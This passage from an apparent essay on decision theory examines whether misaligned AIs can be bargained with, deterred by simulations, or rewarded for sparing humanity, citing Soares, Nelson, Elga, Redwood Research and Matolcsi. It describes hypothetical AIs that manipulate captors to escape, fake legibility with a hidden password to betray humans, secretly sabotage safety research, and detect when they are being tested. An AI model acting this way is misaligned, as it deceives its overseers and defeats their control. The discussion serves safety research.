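This agent has updated on being in the tails branch, but it still pays because paying is evidence about something it values, which makes premise 3 false for it. A CDT agent would refuse, because it cannot affect the other branch. Armstrong regards deals with other real worlds as ordinary acausal trade, and sees no philosophical difference between another world and a part of this one that is out of causal contact. Evidential reasoners can therefore be an exception to the claim that initiators must be updateless. The exception depends on both physics and values, because an evidential reasoner who thinks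 there is only one branch, or cares only about their own, has no reason to pay after tails.

### Whether it is rational to pay

Many decision theorists accept these calculations and still think one should refuse to pay. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes the standard view that it can sometimes be better to be irrational. Suppose Stormy can reveal an indiscretion of Donald's. Exposing her as a blackmailer would hurt him more than paying hush money, so he will pay if he is rational. She knows this, so she blackmails him. If she knew he was irrational enough to expose her, she would leave him alone. On this view, Omega merely rewards a kind of irrationality. Someone who holds this view can still agree that updateful agents don't get the $10,000, so it doesn't undermine the claim that the party initiating a trade must be updateless.

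Updateless choice is harder to defend when the stakes are higher. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* discusses the Bomb case, in which you must take one of two transparent boxes. The right box is safe but costs $100. The left box is free, but you can see that it contains a live bomb, which will kill you if you take that box. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right box if you saw a bomb in the left. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

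Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box. People with this policy save $100 and almost never find a bomb, so before the prediction it is the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than about 10²⁶ dollars. But you can see the bomb, so you know that if you go left, the predictor has made a mistake. It is hard to believe that paying $100 to live would be irrational. The case casts doubt on the idea that the best policy always determines the rational act, though it does not show that updateless agents do worse on average.

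Anthony DiGiovanni objects to updateless choice even at low stakes. In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), he argues that an EDT agent should commit itself in advance if it can. If it could not, he sees no reason for it to decide as though it were still in its earlier position, because the world where the coin landed the other way does not exist. He grants that he cannot refute someone who takes it as a basic principle that decisions should be best from the earlier point of view.

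He finds support in the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which holds that your past and present selves are related much as separate people are. Separate people can each act rationally and still leave all of them worse off. If the same is true of your selves at different times, a predictable loss over time does not prove that any of your choices was irrational.

A symmetrical version of Omega's game does not settle whether an agent should ignore what it has seen. In this version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid on the other result. Payers always end up $9,900 ahead in the actual world, and refusers get nothing. An updateful EDT agent can also pay, because its choice after heads is evidence of what it would have done after tails. The game is therefore an argument for counting such evidence.

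DiGiovanni also accepts a conclusion that Soares and Fallenstein present as a failure of EDT. In their evidential blackmail problem, a trading AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the AI perfectly. He demands $100 million if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI won't pay. An EDT agent that receives the demand pays, because paying means there is no scandal.

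A policy of paying costs $100.2 million on average, and a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million. DiGiovanni replies, about a similar case, that once the message has arrived, an agent cannot both refuse and find that there was no disaster. An EDT agent could still commit beforehand not to pay. This reply defends the choice of an agent that has already received the message, but it does not protect an agent that did not anticipate the researcher.

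Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, is no longer sure, for other reasons, that it is on the right track. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists seven problems that he thinks nobody has definitively solved. The first is indexical values, which are goals that refer to the agent itself, such as wanting money for oneself. The theory assumes that agents do not have such goals, but people seem to. It also assumes that an agent has access to its own source code. People do not, so it is unclear how they should work out whether their decisions are correlated with anyone else's.

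He also considers a population in which most agents are updateless and a few follow CDT. Suppose the shares are 99% and 1%, nobody can tell who is who, and the agents play Critch's version of the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. The updateless agents cooperate because nearly all their partners reason as they do, and they average 1.98 points. The CDT agents defect and average 2.98, so they would not want to become updateless. This is a counterexample to the claim that updateless agents do better everywhere, but it does not affect the argument about Omega, because Omega can tell the two kinds of agent apart.

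### How far back the prior should go

An updateless agent must also choose which earlier beliefs, called its prior, to act on. DiGiovanni thinks an agent that makes itself updateless should use the beliefs it has at that moment, including whatever it has learned by then. In a comment on his essay, Dai replies that this starting point is hard to justify. Suppose you resolve today that, if you ever become convinced you should be updateless, you will act on today's beliefs. When that day comes, you might reflect that your 15-year-old self would have made the same resolution if he had known about the subject. Since he failed to make it only by accident, you might ask why you shouldn't act as if he had.

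DiGiovanni answers that, from his present point of view, there is no mistake to correct. Another commenter asks whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have such power over them. Dai says he does not know which prior will eventually be favoured by philosophy.

Armstrong considers how this applies to agents that might never have existed. He agrees that any reasonable agent would turn itself into one that pays Omega if it thought about the problem early enough. But he sees no profit in paying if the agent first hears of the game when Omega announces tails. To illustrate this, he replaces the toss with the statement that 17 × 19 = 323. You may be unsure for a moment whether this is true, and you could use that moment to commit to paying, but it would be better to do the multiplication.

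Armstrong then imagines Omega telling you that someone with quite different and stupid values had an even chance of being born in your place. If the two possible people could have negotiated before either existed, they might have agreed that whoever was born would help advance the other's goals. But you could not have made such a deal before you existed, and now you would only lose by keeping to it. He compares the deal to insurance that is always on sale too late. He makes exceptions for cases where the other person's world is real and you care about it, where you might be a simulation, or where a large network of agents enforces the deal.

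Armstrong's appeal to profit is also an argument against paying Omega if the game takes the agent by surprise. But an agent could have prepared for Omega, whereas nobody can prepare for anything before existing. An initiator can therefore be updateless about facts it learns during its life without honouring bargains with people who were never born.

Going further back also means relying on a self that knew less. Demski and Garrabrant point out that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Real agents think of new possibilities as they go along, so their earlier selves did not know enough to make all their decisions for them.

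An agent that chooses its policy from an early prior also has to allow for predictors it never meets. A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* introduces a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the agent chooses its policy before it knows which of the two it will meet, paying Omega is the better policy only if the probability of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. If it chooses knowing that it has met Omega but not how the coin landed, it should pay, so it needs to disregard only the result of the toss to trade with Omega.

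## A paperclip maximiser that promises to pay after its release

Omega is stipulated to be a near-perfect predictor, but in a case from Nate Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), people have to predict an AI. The AI is a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a misaligned AI, which values only the number of paperclips and values each one equally. People hold it in a box, meaning a computer with no connection to the outside world. They offer to release it if it will later use half of the reachable universe for things humans want. The reachable universe is whatever an expansion from Earth could claim before cosmic expansion or advanced aliens stopped it.

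Soares argues against a hope he often heard, that an AI following LDT would leave humanity a few stars or galaxies because such agents cooperate with each other. He expects that a real superintelligence would get out by manipulating its captors, and that the decision to release it would fall to a bureaucracy worried about competitors. He sets both problems aside to see whether the bargain would work without them.

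The humans act first, by opening the box. The AI then spends a very long time acquiring resources before it decides how to use them. If the whole reachable universe counts as 1, the outcomes are these:

| | Share for paperclips | Share for humans |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI stays in the box** | 0 | Depends on the next AI |
| **The humans release it and it pays** | ½ | ½ |
| **The humans release it and it keeps everything** | 1 | 0 |

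By the time payment is due, the outcome in the first row is no longer possible. The AI is then like Parfit's hitchhiker after she has reached the city, so a CDT or EDT agent keeps everything. Captors who foresee this will leave the AI in the box, where it makes no paperclips.

The AI initiates the trade here, so it has to be updateless unless something binds it before its release. A CDT agent could bind itself by rewriting its own code while still in the box, if its captors were going to inspect the result. In either case, the humans must be able to tell what kind of AI they have.

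### Making release depend on payment

An updateless AI might still pay nothing. Soares illustrates this with a being called Omicron, who fills both of Newcomb's boxes without predicting anything. An LDT agent takes both boxes, because the contents do not depend on its choice. Likewise, the AI has a reason to pay only if its release depended on whether it would pay.

Let a be the probability that the humans release the AI if it will hand over half, and b the probability that they release it if it will keep everything. For the AI, a policy of handing over half has an expected value of a × ½, and a policy of keeping everything has an expected value of b. The AI therefore hands over half only if a is more than twice b.

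In Soares's example, the humans study the AI's code but don't fully understand it. It looks like an LDT agent, so they put the probability that it will pay at 50%. That gives them an expected quarter of the universe, which is better than they expect from the next AI, so they open the box. But they would have done the same for any traitor that looked similar, so a and b are equal. A traitor gets out just as easily and makes twice as many paperclips. An AI that understands this keeps everything, so the estimate of 50% was far too high.

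Even if people are more likely to release aligned AIs than misaligned ones, this doesn't give the AI a reason to pay, because it takes its own code as given and asks whether the humans' decision about that code depended on what it would later do. Its policy might also be to pay captors who could have detected a betrayal and give nothing to those who could not. The first group would release it because they could see that it would pay them, and the second would release it on a guess. An updateless AI can follow this policy using evidence it gathers after its release, such as scans of its captors' brains.

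Soares compares captors who guess to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. An LDT agent defects against the rock in a prisoner's dilemma, as PrudentBot does against an unconditional cooperator. He allows an exception when cooperating with rocks leads other agents to cooperate. Suppose a tenth of an agent's opponents are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. With Critch's payoffs, an agent that cooperates with everyone averages 2 points. An agent that defects against rocks averages 1.2, because it gets 3 points from each rock but only 1 from each other opponent.

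A paperclip maximiser might pay its gullible captors if enough other trading partners insisted on it. Soares doubts this, because those partners would have to offer more than half a reachable universe of paperclips to make up for the payment. One commenter on the essay is less sure, since aliens whose goals barely conflict with the AI's could have a lot to offer.

The commenters also trace the hope to Yudkowsky, who once argued that smart players should cooperate even on rounds that nobody can check, because weaker players will predict what smart players do. One commenter pointed out that by this reasoning it would seem wise to build a misaligned superintelligence and expect it to treat people well. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant weaker players that could still simulate the smarter ones faithfully, not humans.

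The condition is easier to meet when the AI has promised a smaller share of the universe. Suppose the AI thinks there is a probability e that its captors' decision depended on its conduct, and that otherwise they would have released it anyway. Its expected share is then 1 − e if it keeps everything and 1 − s if it hands over a share s, so it hands over s only when e is greater than s. It would give up half the universe only if e were more than one half. A single star is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, so a very small e would be enough for the AI to give one up.

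Soares thinks a superintelligence could remove even that doubt. Doing so would take about as much evidence as correctly calling 80 coin tosses in a row. The AI might get that evidence by observing that its captors had looked in the wrong part of its code. Another commenter accepts his argument about large shares but thinks misaligned AIs are somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what living people want. For this bargain to secure a trillionth, the AI's doubt would have to stay above one in a trillion. The commenter adds that an AI willing to spend so little might still kill hundreds of millions of people while taking over.

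### False legibility, rival AIs and unclear terms

An AI that intends to pay its captors is better off being legible, meaning that they can work out from its code what it will do. It would benefit even more from appearing legible while planning to betray them. Soares imagines an AI that adds a few obscure parts to its own mind. The humans understand most of the system, find that it looks like an LDT agent, and release it. An alien superintelligence later reads the obscure parts, discovers that the AI cooperates only with those who can name a password hidden there, and gains its cooperation by naming the password. The AI can therefore still trade with more capable partners without paying the humans.

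The paperclip maximiser might also get a better offer from another AI. A commenter supposes that another laboratory is about to release an AI that wants staples. If the paperclip maximiser accepts the humans' terms, the universe will be half paperclips and contain almost no staples. Instead, it could refuse to make itself legible and stay in the box. In return, the staple maximiser would later turn three quarters of the universe into paperclips and the rest into staples. Both AIs prefer this outcome, and the humans get nothing. The rival can always ask for a smaller share than the humans do. But the staple maximiser would be the last to keep its side of the deal, so it too has to be updateless, and the boxed AI has to predict what an AI that may not exist yet will do.

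The parties must also agree on what the humans are buying. Soares supposes for simplicity that people want diamonds. Even a description of diamond such as "four carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern" is ambiguous to a mind that does not think in English, and what people actually want is far harder to define. Training the AI on examples labelled "good" and "bad" may teach it what people would label good, including bad things that look good to them. Humans would therefore have to solve outer alignment, the problem of specifying a goal that captures what they want.

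One commenter objects that a superintelligence will know what people intended, probably better than they do. Yudkowsky answers that the AI would be following what the examples picked out, whatever people had meant by them. The commenter who proposed the staple maximiser gives a better reply, which is that the AI wants to get out, so the humans can refuse to release it until it has translated the terms into its own concepts and explained them. This seems right, but the humans would still have to check the explanation, and a traitor would be just as willing to provide one.

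### Whether people who could verify the bargain would need it

Soares concludes that people who could verify such a bargain could probably build an aligned AI instead. To verify it, they must establish that the AI will do good things because of a logical bargain, and he thinks it would be simpler to establish that an AI will do good things unconditionally.

He also describes how they could use this ability. They build a superintelligence without controlling its goals and keep it suspended unless it writes the code of a second AI. They run the second AI only if they can verify that it would spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on human values. If the first AI refuses, they store it and try another. The first AI does its part while it is still in the box, so it does not need to be updateless. Even a CDT agent would write the code if it trusted the humans to run it, because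 it would prefer 0.1% of the universe to nothing.

A commenter doubts that the AI's share would stay so low. Let p be the probability that a particular AI is the one people happen to build. If every possible AI accepts 0.1%, that AI can expect 0.001p. If they all refuse anything below half and the humans give in, it can expect 0.5p, which is 500 times as much. But the AI that people actually build would do better to accept a final offer of 0.1% than to stay suspended. To hold out, it would have to be updateless about which AI came to exist, and Armstrong sees no benefit in honouring that kind of bargain. Holding out also fails against humans who would never concede, although humans racing another laboratory would find it very hard to wait.

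The conclusion needs two further assumptions. People who can recognise an aligned AI may not know how to design one. Soares's scheme avoids this problem by having the superintelligence write the code. But the humans must then check a design from an adversary that may be far better at hiding flaws than they are at finding them.

He also assumes that checking whether an AI will pay takes as much understanding as checking whether it is aligned. FairBot is a partial counterexample, because it only has to prove one fact about its opponent, not understand its goals. But FairBot's opponents are programs that it can reason about formally. Nobody knows how to derive a comparable proof from the billions of numbers in a large neural network, let alone from the superintelligence it might become.

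The commenters disagree about how hard this check is. One suspects that predicting whether a future AI would reward its makers is harder than aligning it. The commenter who proposed the staple maximiser listed obstacles at length but concluded that small bargains could work if the box were perfect, nobody could manipulate the humans, and the humans could fully understand any AI that tried to be legible. An AI could then get out only if it were the kind that pays. Soares offers his view as a bet and says he is unsure whether people could understand an alien mind well enough for this without already knowing how to build an aligned one. The bet seems reasonable while neural networks remain so poorly understood, but he has not shown that understanding an alien mind this well requires the same knowledge as building an aligned one.

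### Honour and practical reasons

Yudkowsky and Soares restate the position in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider a laboratory that is two months ahead of a reckless competitor, whose AI would destroy both humanity and the laboratory's own AI. The laboratory and its AI therefore have strong reasons to reach an agreement. But even if the AI could bind itself to keep its promise, the humans could not tell whether it had done so or was lying or mistaken. It could offer them tools for reading its mind, but they could not tell whether the tools worked.

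The two authors compare the humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so the purchase is worthwhile only if the car is more than 80% likely to work. A shrewd salesman sells working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everybody else. The buyer has to learn to tell working cars from broken ones, because hearing more promises or deciding that there is no alternative doesn't help.

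Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss an AI that values keeping its word. Such an AI would be another exception to the claim that an initiator must be updateless, because paying would itself achieve something it valued. A paperclip maximiser by definition doesn't value keeping its word, but an AI trained on human writing might. Yudkowsky and Soares think this value is unlikely to survive in a superintelligence. In their account, people evolved a dislike of cheating because it was a simple way to protect their reputations among neighbours they would deal with again. AI training is a different process and would probably not arrive at the same shortcut. Human honour has also been unreliable between parties of very unequal power. For example, European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans.

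Even a sincere promise might not last. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their agreements, but they would treat the superintelligence an AI grows into as a different person, since few adults feel bound by what they promised at age four. They still think people should not be the first to break a deal with an AI, and they object to users who promised ChatGPT money for better answers without meaning to pay.

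### Ordinary deals with weaker AIs

Other researchers propose trading with AIs that are still too weak to take over. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the safety organisation Redwood Research, considers AIs that secretly work against their developers but have no more than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. In return for revealing its misalignment or ceasing to sabotage safety research, such an AI would receive a donation to a foundation whose trustees represent its interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until investigators with better tools could judge whether the AI had kept its side. The humans pay last, so the AI has to trust them. They would try to earn its trust through legal commitments and a record of paying what they promised, and they would not need to be updateless. The AI could side with a later AI instead, but humans already exist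 and can negotiate with it openly. Like Soares, Redwood Research expects an AI that can take over and always wants more resources to ignore such an offer.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends buying things that people can check at once, such as evidence of misalignment, and paying for them promptly. A promise not to take over is much harder to check. This kind of trade can work even if the AI's goals are inconsistent, as long as it behaves better when people offer deals and responds to whether they keep them. Researchers have tested a deal with an AI at least once. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes how Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on the welfare of AI models, let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000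 to causes of its choice. Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. However, the money made no more difference to Claude's behaviour than the chance to take its objections to Fish.

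## Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal to deter a rogue AI with simulations

In 2007, Rolf Nelson asked what people could do about an AI over which they had no power at all, unlike the boxed paperclip maximiser, whose captors could at least refuse to let it out. In a post to the SL4 mailing list, he proposed making the AI doubt that its world is real. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, describes this as the most explicit proposal yet for controlling a future AI with a message written now.

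Nelson supposes that in 2040 people will either build a friendly AI, and all will be well, or accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out some calculation C to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI has absorbed the internet and invented self-replicating nanobots. It is about to turn the Earth into a computer for its calculation, which will kill everyone as a side effect.

Nelson proposes a public promise. If the friendly AI arrives, he will ask it in about 2050 to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed instead, with the same beliefs, goals and observations. The copy runs until it believes it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If the copy attacks, the friendly AI shuts it down before it can finish computing C. If the copy rewrites itself to be friendly and computes C harmlessly, the friendly AI lets it finish. A real rogue AI in 2040 will have read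 about the promise, and it cannot be sure that it is not the copy.

Whether the scheme works depends on the AI's goal. A simulated AI that computes C has really computed it, so the friendly AI can fulfil the copy's goal. A paperclip maximiser, however, might not count simulated paperclips. When LessWrong readers discussed the scheme in 2010, they agreed that it needs an AI whose goal can be completed, such as a finite calculation.

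### How much doubt the AI needs

Nelson worked on the numbers in a series of blog posts that includes *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). He assumes the AI values a complete takeover at 1 and a takeover that leaves people reasonable autonomy at 0.999. If p is the AI's probability that it is in the simulation, attempting a complete takeover is worth 1 − p, and sparing people is worth 0.999. The AI therefore spares people if p is above 0.001.

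Nelson's example is a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to write it as a program. Two programmers toss a coin to decide who builds an AI. One would build a friendly AI and the other would build AIXI by mistake. The first programmer announces that, if she wins, her friendly AI will run AIXI in a simulation of the world in which she lost. AIXI then has two explanations of what it observes, which differ mainly in whether they identify it as the first powerful AI in history or the second. It will spare people if the second explanation is less than about 10 bits longer than the first.

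In a more complicated case, p depends on how likely people were to build a friendly AI and keep the promise. Suppose the rogue AI thinks there was a 10% chance that people would build a friendly AI and, if they did, a 10% chance that they would keep the promise. A history with a simulated rogue AI then has a probability of 1%, and a history with a real one has a probability of 90%, so p is about 1.1%. That is still ten times what Nelson needs.

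One LessWrong reader objected that nobody could simulate every possible rogue AI, since mathematicians alone would want thousands of different constants. Another replied that the friendly AI need only simulate a random sample of the rogue AIs that people might have built. Sampling leaves p unchanged. If there are a thousand equally likely goals and the friendly AI simulates one AI with a goal drawn at random, an AI that wants C is a thousand times less likely to be simulated, but it was also a thousand times less likely to exist in reality.

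### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The rogue AI in this scheme can be a plain CDT agent. If it is in the simulation, attacking causes the friendly AI to shut it down, which is an ordinary causal effect. The scheme relies entirely on the rogue AI's self-locating uncertainty, like that of a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem who suspects that the predictor is simulating her. The AI doesn't have to believe that its choice is linked to anything outside its own world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this way of restraining an AI, through the possibility that it is in a simulation, "anthropic capture".

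Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, published three years before Nelson's proposal, describes the same manoeuvre with a human target. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone. The message says that the Force has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and that the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

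Elga argues that Dr. Evil should surrender, because he should think it exactly as likely that he is the duplicate as that he is himself. He supports this with a case about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and duplicate him whatever the result. Al and the duplicate wake in states that neither can tell apart. Elga makes three claims about whoever wakes:

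1. He should give heads a probability of 10%.
2. He should still give it 10% if he learns that he is Al.
3. He should also give it 10% if he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

The second claim implies that being Al after tails is nine times as likely as being Al after heads. The third implies that being the duplicate after tails is also nine times as likely as being Al after heads. The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, at 45% each, which leaves 5% for each of the two heads possibilities. So Al should be 50% confident that he is Al.

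The third claim is the controversial one. To defend it, Elga supposes that the researchers let only Al wake after heads and only the duplicate after tails. If the person who wakes trusts his memories of being Al, he will conclude that the coin landed heads. He would do so however the coin landed, although it lands tails nine times out of ten.

Not everyone accepts the argument. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that principles of this kind treat uncertainty as if it were known risk and lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that the reasoning is circular.

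These objections barely weaken Nelson's proposal, which needs only a probability above one in a thousand. Elga's principle wouldn't give a probability of one half anyway, because it covers only people who exist in the same possible world. Elga calls it absurd to extend the principle to different worlds, since you would then have to think it as likely as not that you are a brain in a vat. Nelson's rogue AI and its copy belong to alternative histories, so p depends on how likely each history was.

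Elga was uneasy about his own conclusion because Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in the same mental state as his own, each to be tortured if it surrendered. The Force could have answered with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Nelson wrote that a similar move could make an AI impossible to deter, since an evidential reasoner might create many simulated copies of itself. Deterrence could also fail if the AI attacked before it considered the question, or if its makers had programmed it to assume that its world is real. Nelson thought his proposal had a small chance of success but was worth pursuing given the stakes. He also admitted that neither he nor his readers would ever accept such reasoning, and guessed that Elga would not surrender either.

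One LessWrong reader said he would defy such a threat because his simulated self would share his goals and willingly suffer for them. Another pointed out that Nelson's AI cannot reason this way. The original and the copy both want C computed, and it counts equally whether that happens in the simulation or outside it, so the copy has no reason to sacrifice its own calculation.

The AI might also be able to tell whether it is in a simulation. A reader compared the scheme to emissions tests, which some car manufacturers' software detected so that the engine ran cleanly only during the test. Soares expects an AI to notice when it reaches reality because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation. For example, it could factor numbers that would be too hard for the simulator's hardware. Others reply that an AI that has never seen the outside world does not know how much detail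 to expect. Their reply addresses the worry about detail, but simulators still could not fake the answer to a calculation they lack the computing power to do.

### Paying after the danger has passed

In 2050 the people who made the promise know that no rogue AI destroyed them. Running the simulations would use resources and can't change what happened in 2040, so a CDT agent won't do it. An EDT agent won't either, just as it would refuse Omega's request after tails, unless it cares about the other history as a real branch. A rogue AI that foresees this will put p near zero and attack.

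Nelson's solution is to bind people with a promise in advance, so that whoever keeps it need not be updateless. To make the promise easier to keep, a version called the Open Promise commits at most about a hundred-thousandth of humanity's later resources. Nelson also requires it to raise the expected value of the future by at least the same proportion. Lowering the chance of extinction from 50% to just under 49.9995% would meet this requirement. Nobody would have to do anything they considered blatantly unethical, such as inflicting pain on simulated beings.

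The Open Promise also leaves its content to be decided later. People would ask an advanced AI which promise would have been best to make before 2040, and then act as though they had made that promise. This is very close to updateless choice, except that an updateless agent would act this way without a promise.

People in 2050 may break the promise, and Nelson offers nothing that would force them to keep it. Turchin adds that the rogue AI may doubt that anyone would have built a friendly AI, that Nelson will have access to one in 2050, or that it could model the rogue AI. His own version, a letter to future AIs, therefore omits the friendly AI. He argues that unknown simulators may be testing these AIs for benevolence, and that a millionth of an AI's resources would be a small amount to use as a precaution. He notes that for an AI that controlled a galaxy, this would be the energy of 100,000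 stars.

### Threats and offers

Nelson describes his promise as a threat to punish the AI, but whether it is one depends on what the AI wants. A threat is a policy of harming another party unless it complies, even though doing so leaves one worse off, while an offer is a policy of benefiting the other party if it complies. One can tell them apart by asking what would have happened if nobody had tried to influence the other party.

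| Target and what it wants | Nobody tries to influence it | It complies | It refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nelson's AI: wants C computed** | The friendly AI never computes C | The copy computes C | Nobody computes C |
| **Dr. Evil: wants to avoid torture** | There is no duplicate | The duplicate lives comfortably | The duplicate suffers torture |
| **An AI that wants high average reward** | There are no copies | The copies get full reward | The copies get no reward |

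Suppose the two histories are equally likely. Without the scheme, Nelson's AI gets C computed in half of cases. With the scheme, it still gets C in half of cases if it attacks, but in nearly all cases if it spares people. Refusing leaves it no worse off than if Nelson had never made the promise, so for this AI the scheme is an offer. Dr. Evil and the reward-seeking AI face threats, because refusing leaves them worse off than if nobody had approached them.

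The difference matters because an agent may have good reason to ignore threats. In 2010 a LessWrong reader argued that before a rogue AI first looked at the outside world, it would modify itself so that it could not understand threats like Nelson's. The simulators would have to run the AI from the beginning, so they would see that it had made this change before it learned of their promise, and they would know that punishing it was useless.

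One reply was that the simulators could resolve to punish the AI whether or not it had modified itself to ignore threats. Another reader calculated what the AI should do in that case, assuming it has a 99.9% chance of completing C if it takes over the Earth and a 99% chance if it spares people. If the simulators always shut down attackers, modifying itself to ignore threats improves the AI's chances only if it is more than about 99.1% sure that it is real. A third reader questioned whether every simulation of this kind is a threat. If Nelson's scheme is an offer, the AI would be modifying itself to ignore something that could only benefit it.

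Soares accepts that an AI could get more reward by complying with a threat, but argues that LDT agents refuse to give in, because giving in attracts more threats. In his view, people who threaten an AI because the threat might work will fail, since their threat could change an LDT agent's conduct only if they would carry it out even knowing that it had no effect.

Even people stubborn enough to do that might not succeed. Suppose the AI loses 1 unit by complying with a threat and 10 by defying these people. If it gives in, another 20 agents will threaten it too, and it will lose 21 units. If it refuses, those agents will leave it alone, and it will lose only 10. Soares thinks an AI should expect many such agents, including some that would damage their own minds and hide the evidence in order to look stubborn. He calls this a fairly strong guess. The AI's best choice depends on who else it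 expects to meet. If only five other agents were waiting, it would lose 6 units by giving in, so complying would be better.

A CDT agent, by contrast, gives in to avoid the punishment if it thinks it may be in the simulation. Threats are therefore most likely to work on CDT agents, while offers can also work on LDT agents. Matolcsi's proposal uses rewards instead of penalties.

### From deterrence to cooperation

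In later discussions, Nelson's readers turned the scheme into a bargain between equals, in which no one would gain by moving first. Friendly and rogue AIs in different histories would simulate one another, and each would give some weight to the others' goals in the history it controlled. The rogue AI would spare humanity, even though this would hinder its calculation somewhat, and the friendly AI would complete the calculation in the history where humanity had won.

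A reader noted that this bargain can work even if the AI knows that it is real, provided that it trusts the other side and cares about what happens in distant branches. But a plain CDT agent that knows it is real will not take part, because sparing humanity has no causal effect on anything it wants. The rogue AI has to take evidential or logical dependence into account, and once it has learned that it is in the history where humanity lost, it must either regard the other history as real or be updateless.

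The same reader also worried that a surviving civilisation might use all its resources to reward every rogue AI it could imagine. A limit like the one in Nelson's Open Promise would prevent this, but would leave less to offer each AI.

### Commitment races

Suppose simulators commit to punishing every AI that attacks, while the AI commits to ignoring every threat. Each side hopes the other will respond to its commitment. If neither learns of the other's commitment in time, the real AI kills everyone in its history, and the simulators in the other history waste resources on punishments.

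In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes the general danger that agents will race to commit before they learn of each other's commitments. Agents who judge acts only by their consequences have this incentive because they give in to commitments they know about. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Who commits first depends on what each agent knows when it commits, so even agents with no contact can race by thinking about each other.

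The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, shows how this goes wrong. Suppose each driver gets 2 points if both swerve. If only one swerves, he gets 1 point and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, each loses 10. A driver who thinks there is a 95% chance that the other will swerve expects 2.35 points from going straight and 1.95 from swerving. If both drivers start with this belief and bind themselves to act on it, they crash. If either had waited to see what the other had done, he would have swerved and got 1 point.

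Kokotajlo fears that two AIs could do this with ideas of fairness. Each resolves to punish anyone who demands more than their fair share, but they calculate fair shares using different formulas from bargaining theory. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into war. He says he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto argues that this is a basic trade-off. If your actions depend on what you learn about another agent, you can avoid a crash, but the other agent can exploit you by committing first. Ignoring that information prevents this exploitation but risks a crash. Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents need not fear information, because they respond to each new fact as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but answered that agents with different starting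 beliefs will choose to respond to different facts and may adopt policies that clash.

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be clever enough to coordinate, but Soto doubts that intelligence alone is enough. A more capable Go player finds it easier to beat a human, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, more capable agents may find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to cheat one another.

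*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first argued that an agent could resist such pressure simply by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and then hoped only that the proposed solution could stop a conflict from growing into a disaster when two commitments overlap slightly.

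Another suggestion, which a reader made in reply to Soto, is that an agent should update on everything it can work out by thinking, but not on what it observes. It would then never have a reason to stop thinking, and it would still pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss. Soto objects that the line between the two kinds of information is not sharp, and that other agents might still gain by committing before they think. The reader accepted that such an agent would sometimes lose out. It would still be updateless enough for Nelson's purposes, because the friendly AI in 2050 only has to disregard something it has observed, namely that it was built and the rogue AI was not.

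## Dávid Matolcsi's 2024 proposal to reward simulated AIs that spare humanity

The friendly AI in Nelson's scheme could reward a simulated AI only by letting it finish its calculation, which a paperclip maximiser might not value at all. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Dávid Matolcsi proposes to reward simulated AIs with planets in the real universe. People in luckier worlds would give up these planets so that people in unluckier ones survive, so Matolcsi says there is no trick, despite his title.

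### What the AI must do

Matolcsi proposes that if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe, it should run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. Each simulation must fool an AI that is just capable enough to take over the world and has not yet built anything smarter. If computer simulations were not convincing enough, humanity could use physical planets, where life would evolve and build AI under a sky of fake stars.

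When a misaligned AI takes over in a simulation, the winners watch what it does. To earn the reward, it must do three things:

1. It stops anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise does not harm people.
2. It rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them. It must let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only to stop them from wiping themselves out.
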